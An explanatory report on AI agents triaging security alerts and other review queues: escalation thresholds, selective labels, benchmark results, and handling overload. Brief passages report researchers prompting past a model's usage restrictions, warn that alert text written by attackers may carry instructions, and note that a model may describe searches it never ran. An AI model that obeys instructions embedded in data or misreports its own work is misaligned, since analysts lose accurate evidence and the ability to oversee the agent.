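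In the main experiments, a wrong answer cost 1 and a review cost 0.25. If the queue is empty and the expert is fast, the marginal cost is just the 0.25 for the review, and the system should send the expert any question that the model has less than a 75% chance of getting right. If the queue grows so that one more question would add 0.15 in delays, the marginal cost rises to 0.40 and the threshold drops to 60%. A question that the model has a 70% chance of getting right would go to the expert in the first case but not in the second.

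For triage, the model's answer is "close this case", and an error means closing a real case. The rule then resembles the bank's ranking by value per minute, with a weight on review time that changes as the queue does.

### How an agent becomes falsely sure of a category

All these rules depend on estimates of how often the agent is wrong, and the agent gets most of its evidence from the cases it escalates. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which people learn the truth only about cases that an earlier decision selected. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court can find out whether defendants reoffend only if it releases them. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, called verification bias, since at least 1983. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a study can misjudge a test's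 accuracy if only some patients go on to have the definitive test.

Suppose 2% of the alerts in some category are real. Missing one costs $1,000 and a review costs $15, including the delay to other cases. The expected loss from closing such an alert is $20, so the agent should escalate it. But there is a 55% chance that the first 30 alerts analysts review will all be harmless. An agent that relies only on this record will estimate that none are real and close every later alert in the category. Since nobody reviews those alerts, the estimate never changes.

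Bad luck does less damage when it makes a category look too dangerous than when it makes it look too safe, because an underestimate of the danger can last indefinitely. If three of the first 30 alerts happen to be real, the agent overestimates the danger and keeps escalating, and later reviews tend to bring the estimate down.

Saketos and colleagues saw this happen in simulations. They ran a greedy version of their method, which uses the plain average of past results, 100 times on the same set of mathematics questions. It passed 15% to 31% of the questions to the expert, depending on the run. Its avoidable loss ranged from 11 to 10,658, where 1 is the loss from a single wrong answer. Losses were generally largest in the runs that consulted the expert least.

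KL-PBD corrects for this by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy. For each level of confidence, it takes the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. When there have been few reviews, that figure is low and the system keeps asking the expert. If the model has been right in all *n* reviews so far, the pessimistic estimate is

*e*^(−*φ*/*n*), where *φ* = ln *T* + ln(ln *T*)

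and *T* is the number of cases in the planning period. For 100,000 alerts, ten days' worth in the worked example, *φ* is about 14. After 30 harmless alerts, the agent would therefore assume that as many as 37% of the category could be real. After 300, it would still allow for 4.5%.

The table gives results from two of Saketos and colleagues' simulations, each with 100,000 questions. The figures are the average extra loss compared with a rule that uses the model's true accuracy at each confidence level, again in units of one wrong answer.

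| Method | Medical questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 288 |
| KL-PBD with a less cautious estimate | 40 | 94 |
| Greedy version | 2,237 | 1,468 |
| Trusting the model's stated confidence | 2,579 | 146 |
| Cautious estimates, ignoring the queue | 7,611 | 4,655 |

Confidence was the share of 20 attempts in which the model gave the same answer. On the medical questions, the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed, so trusting its confidence gave poor results. On school mathematics, a smaller model's confidence was close to its true accuracy, and trusting it worked better than learning from scratch with KL-PBD. Ignoring the queue was the worst mistake in both. In the simulations, the expert is always right and the model's accuracy never changes. Neither is true in a SOC, where attackers can adopt new methods after the agent has stopped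 escalating a category.

Pessimism also takes many reviews when real cases are rare. In the example of the $15 review, the agent may stop escalating only once it is sure that fewer than 1.5% of the alerts are real. By the formula above, that takes 924 harmless alerts without a single real one. If 2% of a category's alerts are real, the chance of such a run is less than one in 100 million, so the agent would almost never close that category by mistake. But a harmless category would use up nearly two days of the SOC's escalations before the agent could close it, and 20 such categories would use up 37 days. The less cautious version of KL-PBD needs fewer reviews and did better in both simulations. Sharing evidence between similar categories also saves reviews. Lykouris and Weng extend their method in this way, so that a review of one kind of post also improves the estimates for posts with similar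 features.

Even with a cautious estimate, a category may never reach a reviewer. Lykouris and Weng describe a platform with two kinds of post, text and video. Half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the software starts with no information about videos and keeps them by default. Videos also have much shorter lifetimes, so there is less to gain from reviewing each one. A version of BACID that gives every uncertain category the benefit of the doubt still lets only a few videos wait for review at a time. Reviewers always take the next post from the longer queue, which is text, so they almost certainly never see a video, and the software never learns that it should remove videos.

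The rule goes wrong because it counts only a review's benefit to the post being reviewed. Reviewing a few videos would also improve the decision on every later video. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue for posts of any type that the software cannot yet confidently classify. It holds one post at a time, and reviewers take that post before any other.

The SOC could likewise reserve 40 of its 500 places for categories it knows little about. Raising escalations from 500 to 700 was assumed to catch five more real alerts, or one for every 40 extra places. By reserving 40 places, the SOC would therefore miss at least one more real alert a day in the short run, unless the reserved reviews caught some.

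Retraining a model as if reviewed cases were typical can make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues warn that this may amplify the model's blind spots, because reviewers see every escalated item but only a sample of those that pass. Their system records why each item was reviewed and retrains on a mix of representative, uncertain and recent items. They tested it on six months of past data, letting the lowest-scoring half of items pass. The retrained model missed 13.3% of low-quality items on average, compared with 17.7% for a model retrained on a representative random sample.

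### What the formulas leave out

Some losses, such as the harm from a missed suicide threat, have no agreed price and cannot be estimated the way a bank estimates the cost of a stolen payment. A manager may still be able to work out how large a loss would have to be to change the decision. Case A should go ahead of case B if the loss at stake in A exceeds $90,000. A manager who is sure that the harm is worse than that can put A first without settling on an exact figure. If reasonable people would disagree about whether the harm exceeds that threshold, the choice is a matter of policy, and someone with the authority to make it should do so before the agent starts work.

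An organisation may decide that a person must see every case in some categories, whatever the formula recommends. A platform might include credible threats to life, and a SOC might include any alert on the accounts that control its whole network. These mandatory cases need their own reserved places in the queue. KL-PBD treats escalation as impossible when the queue is full, and BACID admits no more posts of a type once enough are waiting. Under either rule, a surge of cases could cause the agent to decide even the most serious case without a person.

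If 60 alerts a day fall into mandatory categories, the SOC has 440 places left to fill by ranking. The list of categories has to be short, because every addition leaves fewer places for other alerts. It is also safer to define the categories by facts that exist before the agent investigates, such as the type of account or the detector that fired. An agent that judges for itself whether an alert threatens the whole network can find reasons not to escalate it. With mandatory review, analysts also keep learning which alerts in these categories are real threats, so the agent cannot become overconfident about them.

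Delay can make a review worthless, and the average delay doesn't show how often this happens. In the worked example, the average time to a verdict rises from minutes to hours as escalations approach capacity. If an analyst must act within an hour to stop an intruder, a review on a day that busy loses most of its value. The agent should estimate how much harm a person could still prevent when the review is likely to happen, and analysts should take cases with a deadline first. A post that people will soon stop reading can do little further harm, whereas the whole loss from a payment about to leave the bank can still be prevented, but only for a few minutes.

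Ranking by money can also leave whole groups of people without any review. Suppose a customer has a 30% chance of having lost $500 to fraud, and the case would take ten minutes to check. Checking it is worth $15 a minute. If the bank only has time for cases worth at least $20 a minute, nobody will look at this one, although fraud is 15 times as likely as in case A. Customers with small balances will keep falling below the cutoff, and fraudsters who work out what it is can keep their thefts small enough to avoid review.

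The bank cannot tell from its records what it is missing, because it has no verdicts on those customers' cases. Hospitals face the same difficulty. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* notes that who gets tested depends on patients' characteristics, doctors' judgement and the resources available, and cites research in which unequal testing produced biased training data. Escalating the cases that are hardest for software does not reliably help. Leitão and colleagues cite a study in which letting a model decline difficult cases could widen existing gaps between groups.

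Some deferral methods include a penalty for unequal error rates, but DeCCaF does not, and Alves and colleagues leave fairness to future work. Calculating such a penalty also requires verdicts on cases from every customer group. The bank could reserve some reviews for each group, regardless of the sums involved, and check a random sample of the cases it closes for fraud.

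## Investigating a case before closing it

An agent should need stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, because usually no one looks again at an alert that was wrongly closed. How much stronger depends on the consequences of wrongly closing an alert compared with those of escalating one unnecessarily.

### How sure an agent should be before it closes

If a missed intrusion costs the SOC $10,000 and a review costs $15, closing an alert is cheaper than escalating it only if the probability that the alert is real is below 0.15%. The agent therefore has to be more than 99.85% sure that an alert is harmless before closing it.

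An agent in doubt about an alert can keep looking before it escalates, which is much cheaper than a review by an analyst. The most elaborate agent described below costs about 11 cents per alert. A stricter standard for closing alerts should therefore lead mainly to more searching, and to more escalations only where searching does not settle the matter. This reduces the risk of sending analysts more doubtful alerts than they can handle.

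In the worked example 1% of alerts are real, which is nearly seven times the limit of 0.15%. The investigation has to make up the difference, and an empty search result helps only if a real attack would probably have left something to find:

odds of a real alert after an empty search = odds before × (chance of an empty search if real ÷ chance of an empty search if harmless)

In the certutil alert, either an employee or an intruder has encoded a file, and the agent searches for signs that the file left the network. If this search finds a transfer in 90% of attacks and comes back empty in 95% of harmless cases, an empty result lowers the probability of an attack from 1% to 0.11%, and the agent can close the alert. If the traffic log had stopped recording, the search would come back empty whether or not there was an attack, and the probability would still be 1%. If the log is down a fifth of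 the time and the agent does not check whether it was recording, an empty result lowers the probability only to 0.29%, so the agent should escalate.

### Five methods on the same 1,247 alerts

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that tests how agents investigate. It replays four days of recorded activity from a simulated company through Wazuh, an open-source security monitoring system. The agent receives one alert and decides what else to look up, such as related alerts, records that mention a particular user or address, or unusual patterns. It then escalates or closes the alert.

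Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from a staged attack. Most of these came from web scanning, with 126 from guessing the addresses of hidden pages and 94 from searching for weaknesses in WordPress, the website software. Three came from a scan for other services, and two from the intruder gaining higher privileges on a machine.

The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They published some of the counts below, and the rest can be calculated from their totals and F1 scores.

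| Method | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each in light of the last | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
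| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then asks and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text and missed 67 more attack alerts. The same model with the same tools could catch most of the alerts that individual methods missed, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one method. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five methods did would have caught those 199, but it would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts and investigated every alert five times.

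Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. When an investigation returned no records, four of the five methods closed at least 88% of attack alerts, and the fifth, Direct-Prompt, closed 80%. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records and 30.3% when it found at least one.

This habit is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Across the five methods, agents closed alerts 1,148 times without having found a record, and they were right 937 times. The other 211 alerts (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert closed after finding nothing was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. The empty searches had contributed nothing, and the agents were relying on the base rate. When they closed an alert after finding at least one record, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

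More searching did not solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% when two did. Attacks that leave few traces may also be harder to recognise, so this pattern does not prove that the empty results caused the closures. But on the 120 attack alerts where both systems found records, ReAct escalated 79 and Direct-Prompt escalated a similar number, 85. ReAct seems to have done worse mainly because it more often found no records.

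Having an agent review its own verdict made its decisions less accurate overall. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned correct closures into needless escalations, which waste analysts' time. Chain-of-Verification withdrew many correct escalations, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

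On other tasks, self-review often helps. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Self-Refine raised models' average score on a set of difficult science questions from 18.6% to 40.7%. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) also found that self-review generally helped, although on the hardest tests it changed as many as 13.25% of all answers from right to wrong. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), a small model gained 25.5 percentage points on school mathematics even though it made 19.1% of its correct answers wrong.

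Much of the contrast comes from how many first answers are right. Before its review stage, Self-Refine had made 1,130 correct decisions about alerts and 117 wrong ones. Review repaired 14% of the wrong decisions and spoiled only 7% of the right ones, but because there were nearly ten times as many right ones, it spoiled more decisions than it repaired. A model that gets most science questions wrong has few right answers to spoil on a second attempt. In triage, most first verdicts are right because most alerts are harmless, so a reviewer must very rarely overturn a correct verdict to improve the results.

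New evidence or a separate reviewer might help an agent correct its own errors. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 reversals without retrieving any new record. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study in which 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they appeared to come from someone else. The average rate of this blind spot was 64.5%.

Agents also didn't consistently search more before closing an alert. Depending on the method, they made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. With four of the five methods, fewer searches found something before closing than before escalating. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 such searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Some difference is natural, since signs of an attack are themselves records that a search can find. But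 agents often had less evidence for closing an alert, even though nobody would check that decision.

### How AIDA works

Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent called AIDA to correct these failures. Its parts share a ledger to which they can add entries but whose existing entries they cannot change. An investigation goes through four steps:

1. The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and requests up to five searches. It then has to commit to a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it.
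2. The Executor, a program with no language model, runs each search as the Strategist requests it and enters the result in the ledger. It distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.
3. The Adversary, a separate call to the language model, receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for gaps that could change it.
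4. The Judge, another separate call, weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. To escalate, it needs concrete signs of malicious activity. To close, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or a search complete enough to justify closing. If something important is missing, it can send the Strategist back to look for it, for up to three rounds in all.

In one case, Wazuh raised an alert about an employee logging in to the mail server. The Strategist found seven successful logins from one address in three minutes and proposed escalating, with 95% confidence, because the pattern resembled a script. The Adversary objected that no logins had failed or come from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

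AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and escalated 12 harmless ones. It made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods. Most of that increase was warranted, because a perfect agent would have escalated 18.0%. AIDA escalated 95 more alerts than Direct-Prompt, and 84 of them were attack alerts.

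The argument between the agents contributed less to this result than the design suggests. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times and was right every time, but in each case it cancelled the escalation of a harmless alert. It never rescued an attack alert that the Strategist wanted to close, and with GPT-4.1 it never asked for a second round. The researchers also removed parts of AIDA and tested what was left on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attack-related:

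| Version | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Text processed per alert (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attack alerts as the full system. Adding the other two avoided four needless escalations but used more than five times as much text as the Strategist alone. For a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, the full system would cost about $1,090 a day and the Strategist alone perhaps $200. If the small differences in the table are real, the extra $890 would spare analysts about 160 reviews a day. At $15 a review, that saving would justify the cost even without better detection.

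Most of the fall in missed attacks therefore seems to come from how the Strategist investigates. Its instructions state that closing is the higher-stakes decision and that a lack of supporting events does not show that an alert is harmless. A single agent with these instructions did far better than the single agents in the original comparison, which is the best evidence in the experiment for a stricter standard for closing alerts.

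Some of the improvement, however, may come from hints in the instructions that suit this particular attack. The instructions tell the Strategist that, for scans, the alert's own text may be the only clue, and they mention traces such as the names of attackers' tools. Nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from scans. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated company.

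### Two detection rules that beat AIDA

If AIDA's error rates carried over to the worked example, it would escalate about 213 alerts a day, 97 of them real, and leave more than half of the 500 places free. The make-up of the test sample is a reason not to expect this. Tsegai and colleagues list the alerts by the detection rule that raised them. Two rules, both triggered when a web server rejects a request with an error, account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and for no harmless ones. A program could escalate every alert from those two rules, close everything else and do better than AIDA:

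| Method | Attack alerts caught | Harmless alerts escalated | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate on two rules | 220 (97.8%) | 0 | 0.989 |
| AIDA | 218 (96.9%) | 12 | 0.958 |
| Direct-Prompt | 134 (59.6%) | 1 | 0.744 |

Nobody could have chosen those two rules without knowing the answers. The program would also do badly at a real company, where broken links and mistyped addresses cause the same errors all day. But its success means that the agents rarely had to distinguish an attack from harmless activity that triggered the same rule. AIDA caught one of the five attack alerts that did not come from web scanning. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the 3.1% is almost no evidence about other kinds of attack.

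Some of these cases may be impossible to settle from the logs. Three of AIDA's seven misses had log entries identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number. An agent would need other information, such as a list of approved maintenance work, to tell them apart.

The high miss rates of the other five methods also call for caution. All 225 attack alerts came from one staged intrusion, and even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 of them, so every method would have brought the intrusion to an analyst's attention. The experiment is more informative about how agents go wrong than about how many intrusions a SOC would miss.

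Much simpler software also does well on this attack. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) ranked Wazuh's alerts from the same scenario without a language model. It measured the probability that a random attack alert would rank above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking by each detection rule's severity level scored 0.99, and ranking by the number of alerts from the same machine at around the same time scored 1.00.

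Other data are harder. Across eight sets of alerts, severity alone averaged 0.72, while a combination of five simple measures averaged 0.92, with the weights for each set based on results from the other seven. On the network alerts from the same scenario, 44 of 9,186 were real, and the combination put 43 of them in the top tenth. It processed 413 alerts a second on a desktop computer, but the best version also uses later alerts, so it must wait at least half an hour before ranking. Uetz and colleagues argue that language models should beat this baseline to justify their cost. A SOC can run the comparison on its own past alerts before it buys an agent.

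Tsegai and colleagues also tried AIDA on a second simulated company, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless ones. With so few attack alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 1% to 24%. The test is also not independent, because all eight scenarios in the collection contain the same attack, with variations in timing, order and the steps included (*DeepChronos*, 2026).

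In the one case the agents missed, an intruder was guessing web addresses. The Strategist searched for one address that the intruder had tried only once and found only the original alert. All three language-model agents accepted this as enough. A search for the computer that sent the request would probably have found the other guesses.

Results also depend heavily on the model. AIDA did as well on the 300 alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, as with GPT-4.1, but it missed 39% of the attack alerts with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B. An operator who changes the model therefore has to repeat the test.

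### Other tests of triage agents

Newer models have done better when they were given the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave agents each alert with a recording of the relevant network traffic. GPT-5 caught 52 of 55 real alerts and escalated none of the 80 harmless ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught 54 and escalated seven harmless ones. These results are far better than those of the five methods in ALERT-BENCH, but the agents did not have to decide where to look, so the improvement could come from better models, an easier task or both.

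A harder part of the same study suggests that newer models are less likely to stop too soon. Agents faced 229 questions about 25 attacks. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of them, typically after four or five failed attempts, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave up on fewer than 2%. GPT-5 still answered 15% incorrectly, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 11%. GPT-5 also ran into usage restrictions, which the researchers used a prompt designed to bypass so that it would finish every scenario. If a model refuses to continue because of such restrictions, an operator should treat the investigation as unfinished, not as a sign that the alert is harmless.

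Letting an agent answer "uncertain" can prevent it from closing an alert on too little evidence. Eilertsen and colleagues ran four models 100 times each on logs from an attack. When the models were given only the alert and a summary of the logs, none identified the attack in any run. GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time, while Gemma 3 answered "benign" every time. Once the models could search the logs, they identified the attack in 81% to 100% of runs and called it benign in at most 4%.

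However, GPT-5-mini also answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs on harmless logs. If uncertain alerts go to analysts, it would have missed nothing in this test but saved them no work. The other three models correctly called the harmless logs benign in 52% to 89% of runs. The test included only one attack, so it measured how consistent the models were but not how many kinds of attack they could recognise.

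How a system handles an uncertain verdict matters as much as whether it allows one. CORTEX, the multi-agent system that Wei and colleagues tested, cautiously escalates an alert if any of its lines of inquiry gives grounds to do so. But its categories for alerts that need no action include "Undetermined", defined as insufficient evidence, so an investigation that found too little can end the same way as one that found a harmless explanation. Wei and colleagues report that false positives fell from 24.9% with a single agent to 14.2% with CORTEX, but they give no separate figure for missed attacks, so their results cannot show how often an undetermined alert was real.

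### A checklist for closing

These failures suggest four questions that an agent should answer before it closes an alert. The last column gives possible answers for the certutil alert.

| Question | What the agent records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What did it search? | Each query, the period it covered and the number of records it found | The same command on the previous 30 nights: 30 matches, all from the backup account. Outgoing transfers in the next 24 hours: none |
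| Was the data source working? | Other records from the same machine and period, or a successful search for an event known to have happened | The traffic log contains ordinary web visits from this computer throughout the 24 hours |
| What would have shown harm? | The finding that would have led it to escalate, and whether this source could contain it | A transfer of the encoded file to an outside address, which the traffic log would include |
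| What remains unknown? | Any open question, and whether the answer could change the verdict | Whether someone copied the file to a USB drive, which the traffic log would not include |

In this example, the command belongs to a nightly backup, which gives the agent a positive reason to close the alert. The search for transfers found nothing, which supports that explanation but would not be enough by itself. If the agent had found no earlier matches, the question about the USB drive would matter much more, and the agent should search the computer's own records before deciding.

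A log can work properly and still not record the evidence an agent needs. *DeepChronos* notes that some steps of the attack in this collection are not visible in network traffic at all. An agent that searches only network traffic will never find those steps. Asking what would have shown harm is meant to catch this mistake.

Ordinary software should fill in the search record and the check on the data source, because a language model may describe a search it never ran. AIDA's Executor does this for searches. Attackers write many of the fields in security logs, as *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out, so the agent must treat alert text as data and never as instructions.

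The checklist is inferred from these experiments, so a SOC should test it on past alerts with known outcomes. It could run the same agent with and without the checklist and count the real alerts the agent closes, the harmless ones it escalates and the searches it makes. If the checklist only makes the agent write longer explanations, the first two counts will stay the same.

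## Handling cases that can be neither reviewed nor safely closed

A strict standard for closing alerts will sometimes leave an agent with more to escalate than analysts can review. Suppose that one day the SOC in the worked example receives 16,000 alerts instead of 10,000. Of these, 160 are real, some of them from the same incident. The agent closes 15,200 as harmless, 16 of them wrongly, and decides a person should review the other 800. The analysts can review only 500. The agent selects alerts in the mandatory categories first, ranks the rest and sends 500 in total, of which 120 are real. That leaves 300 alerts, 24 of them real.

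The agent cannot honestly call those 300 alerts harmless. On average, each has an 8% chance of being real, more than 50 times the 0.15% limit below which closing is cheaper than a review. Leaving them all in the queue would not work either. After setting aside reviews for its audit, the SOC has about 100 spare in a normal week, so analysts would need three weeks to clear the extra alerts, which is far too slow to stop an intruder.

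### Why unreviewed cases need their own record

Recording an alert as "harmless" when it was "not reviewed for lack of capacity" presents a staffing shortage as a conclusion about the alert. If the agent records the 300 as harmless, they disappear among 15,500 closed alerts. A random audit of 100 closed alerts would include about two of them and would have about a six in seven chance of missing all 24 real ones. Managers could not tell whether they needed a better agent or more analysts. If engineers later trained the agent on its own records, it would learn from those 24 to treat similar alerts as harmless.

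The police in Houston, Texas, created a separate record for such cases, and their experience shows that a label achieves little by itself. Until 2016, according to the Houston Police Department's *Use of the SL Code* (2024), investigators used a single code, "Suspended", for cases with no leads, cases in which patrol officers had already arrested someone, and cases with leads that nobody was free to follow. The department then gave the last group its own code, "Suspended – Lack of Personnel", so that it could count those cases. By February 2024, staff had applied the code to 264,371 incidents. An independent committee later put the total at nearly 269,000, including more than 4,400 involving sexual assault, according to KPRC 2's *Mayor’s independent review into suspended Houston police cases complete* (2024).

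The code had no written limits, so units used it for violent crimes as well as thefts. It also had no deadline. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Houston Police Department release final report on suspended case investigation*, the acting police chief told the city council that the original plan was to return to the cases, which were supposed to be non-violent, once staffing improved. Staffing did not improve, and in June 2024 the department had 485 fewer employees than in 2014.

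Houston Police Department lists seven occasions when someone could have noticed the scale of the problem. In 2016, internal auditors found that the sex crimes units had suspended 34.7% of their cases, and noted that this was lower than in most comparable divisions. In 2021, a sergeant warned a senior officer about the "optics" of the code's name. The department shortened the name in the software's menu to "Suspended", which removed the reason for the suspension, and kept using the code.

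A DNA match led to the discovery. In September 2023 a man broke into a home and sexually assaulted a resident, and his DNA matched evidence from a sexual assault a year earlier. A supervisor had suspended the earlier case for lack of personnel, although the file contained enough leads to identify a possible suspect.

The separate code at least let the department find every case again. By 22 July 2024, officers had reviewed 176,221 of them. The divisions' figures add up to 364 cases that ended in arrest charges and another 110 that ended in arrest warrants, together about 0.3% of those reviewed. Of the 81,079 cases with a final outcome, 71% had no leads. Some leads may have gone cold while the cases waited, and in other cases the legal time limit for prosecution had passed, so these figures probably understate what a prompt review would have achieved.

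Charges were also about 20 times as common in cases reviewed by the division for assaults and family violence (251 of 61,074) as in those reviewed by the property crimes division (11 of 55,626), yet both kinds of case carried the same code. A SOC should keep the agent's estimate of risk in the record of each unreviewed alert, so that anyone who finds time later knows which to review first.

### What later review found in Arizona

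Arizona's child protection agency also used an accurate label, "not investigated". Reports of abuse to its hotline rose while the state was cutting staff. Chapin Hall's *Arizona Department of Child Safety Independent Review* (2015) puts the increase at 44% between 2009 and 2014. A special unit began reading reports before they reached field offices, "like a triage team", in the words of Lincoln Daily News, and gave that label to those it thought less serious. In 2013 it closed about one report in 12 this way. The practice was discovered only after two police agencies asked what had happened to two abuse cases.

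The state then sent caseworkers to follow up all 6,596 reports, according to the Arizona Department of Economic Security's *Child Welfare Reporting Requirements Semi-Annual Report* (2014). By June 2014, 342 of the reports had led to the removal of 567 children from their homes. Of the 6,494 investigations that caseworkers had finished, 95% required no further monitoring or services.

The unit had some skill at choosing. The state removed about nine children for every 100 of these reports, compared with about 25 for every 100 reports it received in the six months to March 2014. But nine in 100 is a high rate for cases that nobody was going to visit. The unit had closed reports because they were less urgent than the others, and the agent would make the same mistake if it recorded its bottom 300 alerts as harmless.

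The state also received later reports about the families in 1,194 of the 6,596 cases (18%). Most of the removals up to January 2014 had followed a later report and had taken place before the scandal broke (Associated Press, 2014). An agent should therefore automatically reopen an unreviewed case when a related one arrives and rank the two together. It can do so only if the first record is still searchable and is not marked "harmless".

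### What the agent can do while no reviewer is free

**Merging related cases** is usually the easiest way to save reviews. An analyst who is already looking at an infected laptop can deal with 20 more alerts from that laptop in a few extra minutes. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an Amazon team whose agents investigate software failures. The agents share a tracker, so when ten of them notice the same incident, they file only one ticket. However, an analyst could close a real alert along with a group of harmless ones that it only resembles. The agent should therefore merge alerts based on shared facts, such as the same machine and the same file, and show the analyst every alert it merged.

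**Asking for more evidence** takes other people's time. Houston's vehicle crimes division sends hit-and-run victims postcards asking for repair estimates, which help it decide how serious each case is. A security operations center's agent can ask employees whether they made an unusual login. It must use a channel that an intruder in the account could not use to reply, and it should not treat a missing reply as evidence that the login was legitimate. The agent can also look for more evidence itself. Somarouthu's team runs ambiguous judgments through models from three providers and treats disagreement as a reason to investigate further.

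**Another team** may have time to review cases but lack the access or training. Houston borrowed officers from other divisions to help with its backlog. Those officers could not enter outcome codes for the assault division, so its own staff had to do it. A separate team checked 2,450 completed reviews of sexual assault and family violence cases and found that 38% needed more work, often because the file did not show clearly whether anyone had tried to contact the victim. A transfer should count only when the receiving team accepts the case. Until then, the alert should stay in the SOC's queue, because otherwise it may not be in any team's queue.

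**A reversible protective step** limits the damage while a case waits. The agent might end a login session, delay a payment or cut a laptop off from the network for a few hours. Most of the people affected will have done nothing wrong, so the step is worth taking only if

*p* × *L* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

where *p* is the chance that the case is real, *L* the loss if it is, *s* the share of the loss that the step would prevent and *c* the cost of the step when the case is harmless. With an 8% chance of a $10,000 intrusion and a step that prevents half the loss, the left side is $400. The step is then justified if it costs a harmless user less than about $435. Making an employee log in again would pass easily, but shutting down a payroll server on payday would not. The step also needs an expiry time, since an account that stays locked because nobody looked at the case has in effect received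 a guilty verdict.

**Holding a case** for later review works only if a reviewer will be available. With about 14 spare reviews a day, the SOC can promise to review roughly 40 held alerts within three days, but it could not keep that promise for 300.

The consequence of missing a review deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. Meta automatically closes most user reports if nobody reviews them within 48 hours and its software has not found a high likelihood of a violation. Reports of child sexual abuse material are exempt. *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, describes a user who reported an AI-generated nude image of an Indian public figure. The report and the user's later appeal both closed automatically without review. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case, and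 accepted that leaving it up had been an error.

In another case, a user reported a post about a Syrian activist three times in February 2023. No moderator looked at it, and it stayed up for nearly two years, according to the Oversight Board. The Board chose which cases to hear, so these cases do not show how often automatic closure leaves harmful posts up. In its ruling on the AI-generated images, the Board said it did not have enough information about Meta's overall use of automatic closure to recommend a general change.

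Closing cases automatically at a deadline keeps the queue short but does nothing for the person who made the report. Cases that miss the deadline could instead go to a named manager, who must find a reviewer or approve the closure. This takes up the manager's time, which gives them a reason to fix the shortage of reviewers, but it is practical only if few cases miss the deadline.

**Closing the case as unreviewed** is the last resort. The record should give the reason, the agent's estimate of the risk and the evidence it failed to obtain. Anyone who reported the case should be told that nobody examined it. The Oversight Board points out that Meta's users may not know when this has happened, and a person who thinks a moderator rejected their complaint has less reason to seek help elsewhere.

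### The overload day, alert by alert

The SOC can combine these measures. In this example, 120 of the 300 alerts share a machine and a cause with cases analysts are already reviewing. The network team agrees to take another 30. The agent contacts the owners of 75 accounts, and 50 confirm that the activity was theirs. The other 25 deny it or don't answer, so their alerts move up the list, and the agent holds them along with the 15 riskiest of the remaining 75 alerts.

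| What happens to the alerts | Alerts | Probably real | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged with cases under review | 120 | 6 | Extra minutes on those cases |
| Accepted by the network team | 30 | 2 | 30 of that team's reviews |
| Closed as harmless after the owner's confirmation | 50 | 0 | Interrupting employees |
| Held for up to three days, with a protective step | 40 | 10 | 40 later reviews, and disruption to about 30 harmless users |
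| Closed as unreviewed | 60 | 6 | Probably six missed attacks |
| Total | 300 | 24 | |

If the agent closed all 300, people would see 120 of the day's 160 real alerts, or 75%. With these measures they see 138, or 86%, although ten of those may reach an analyst up to three days late. On a normal day they see 90%.

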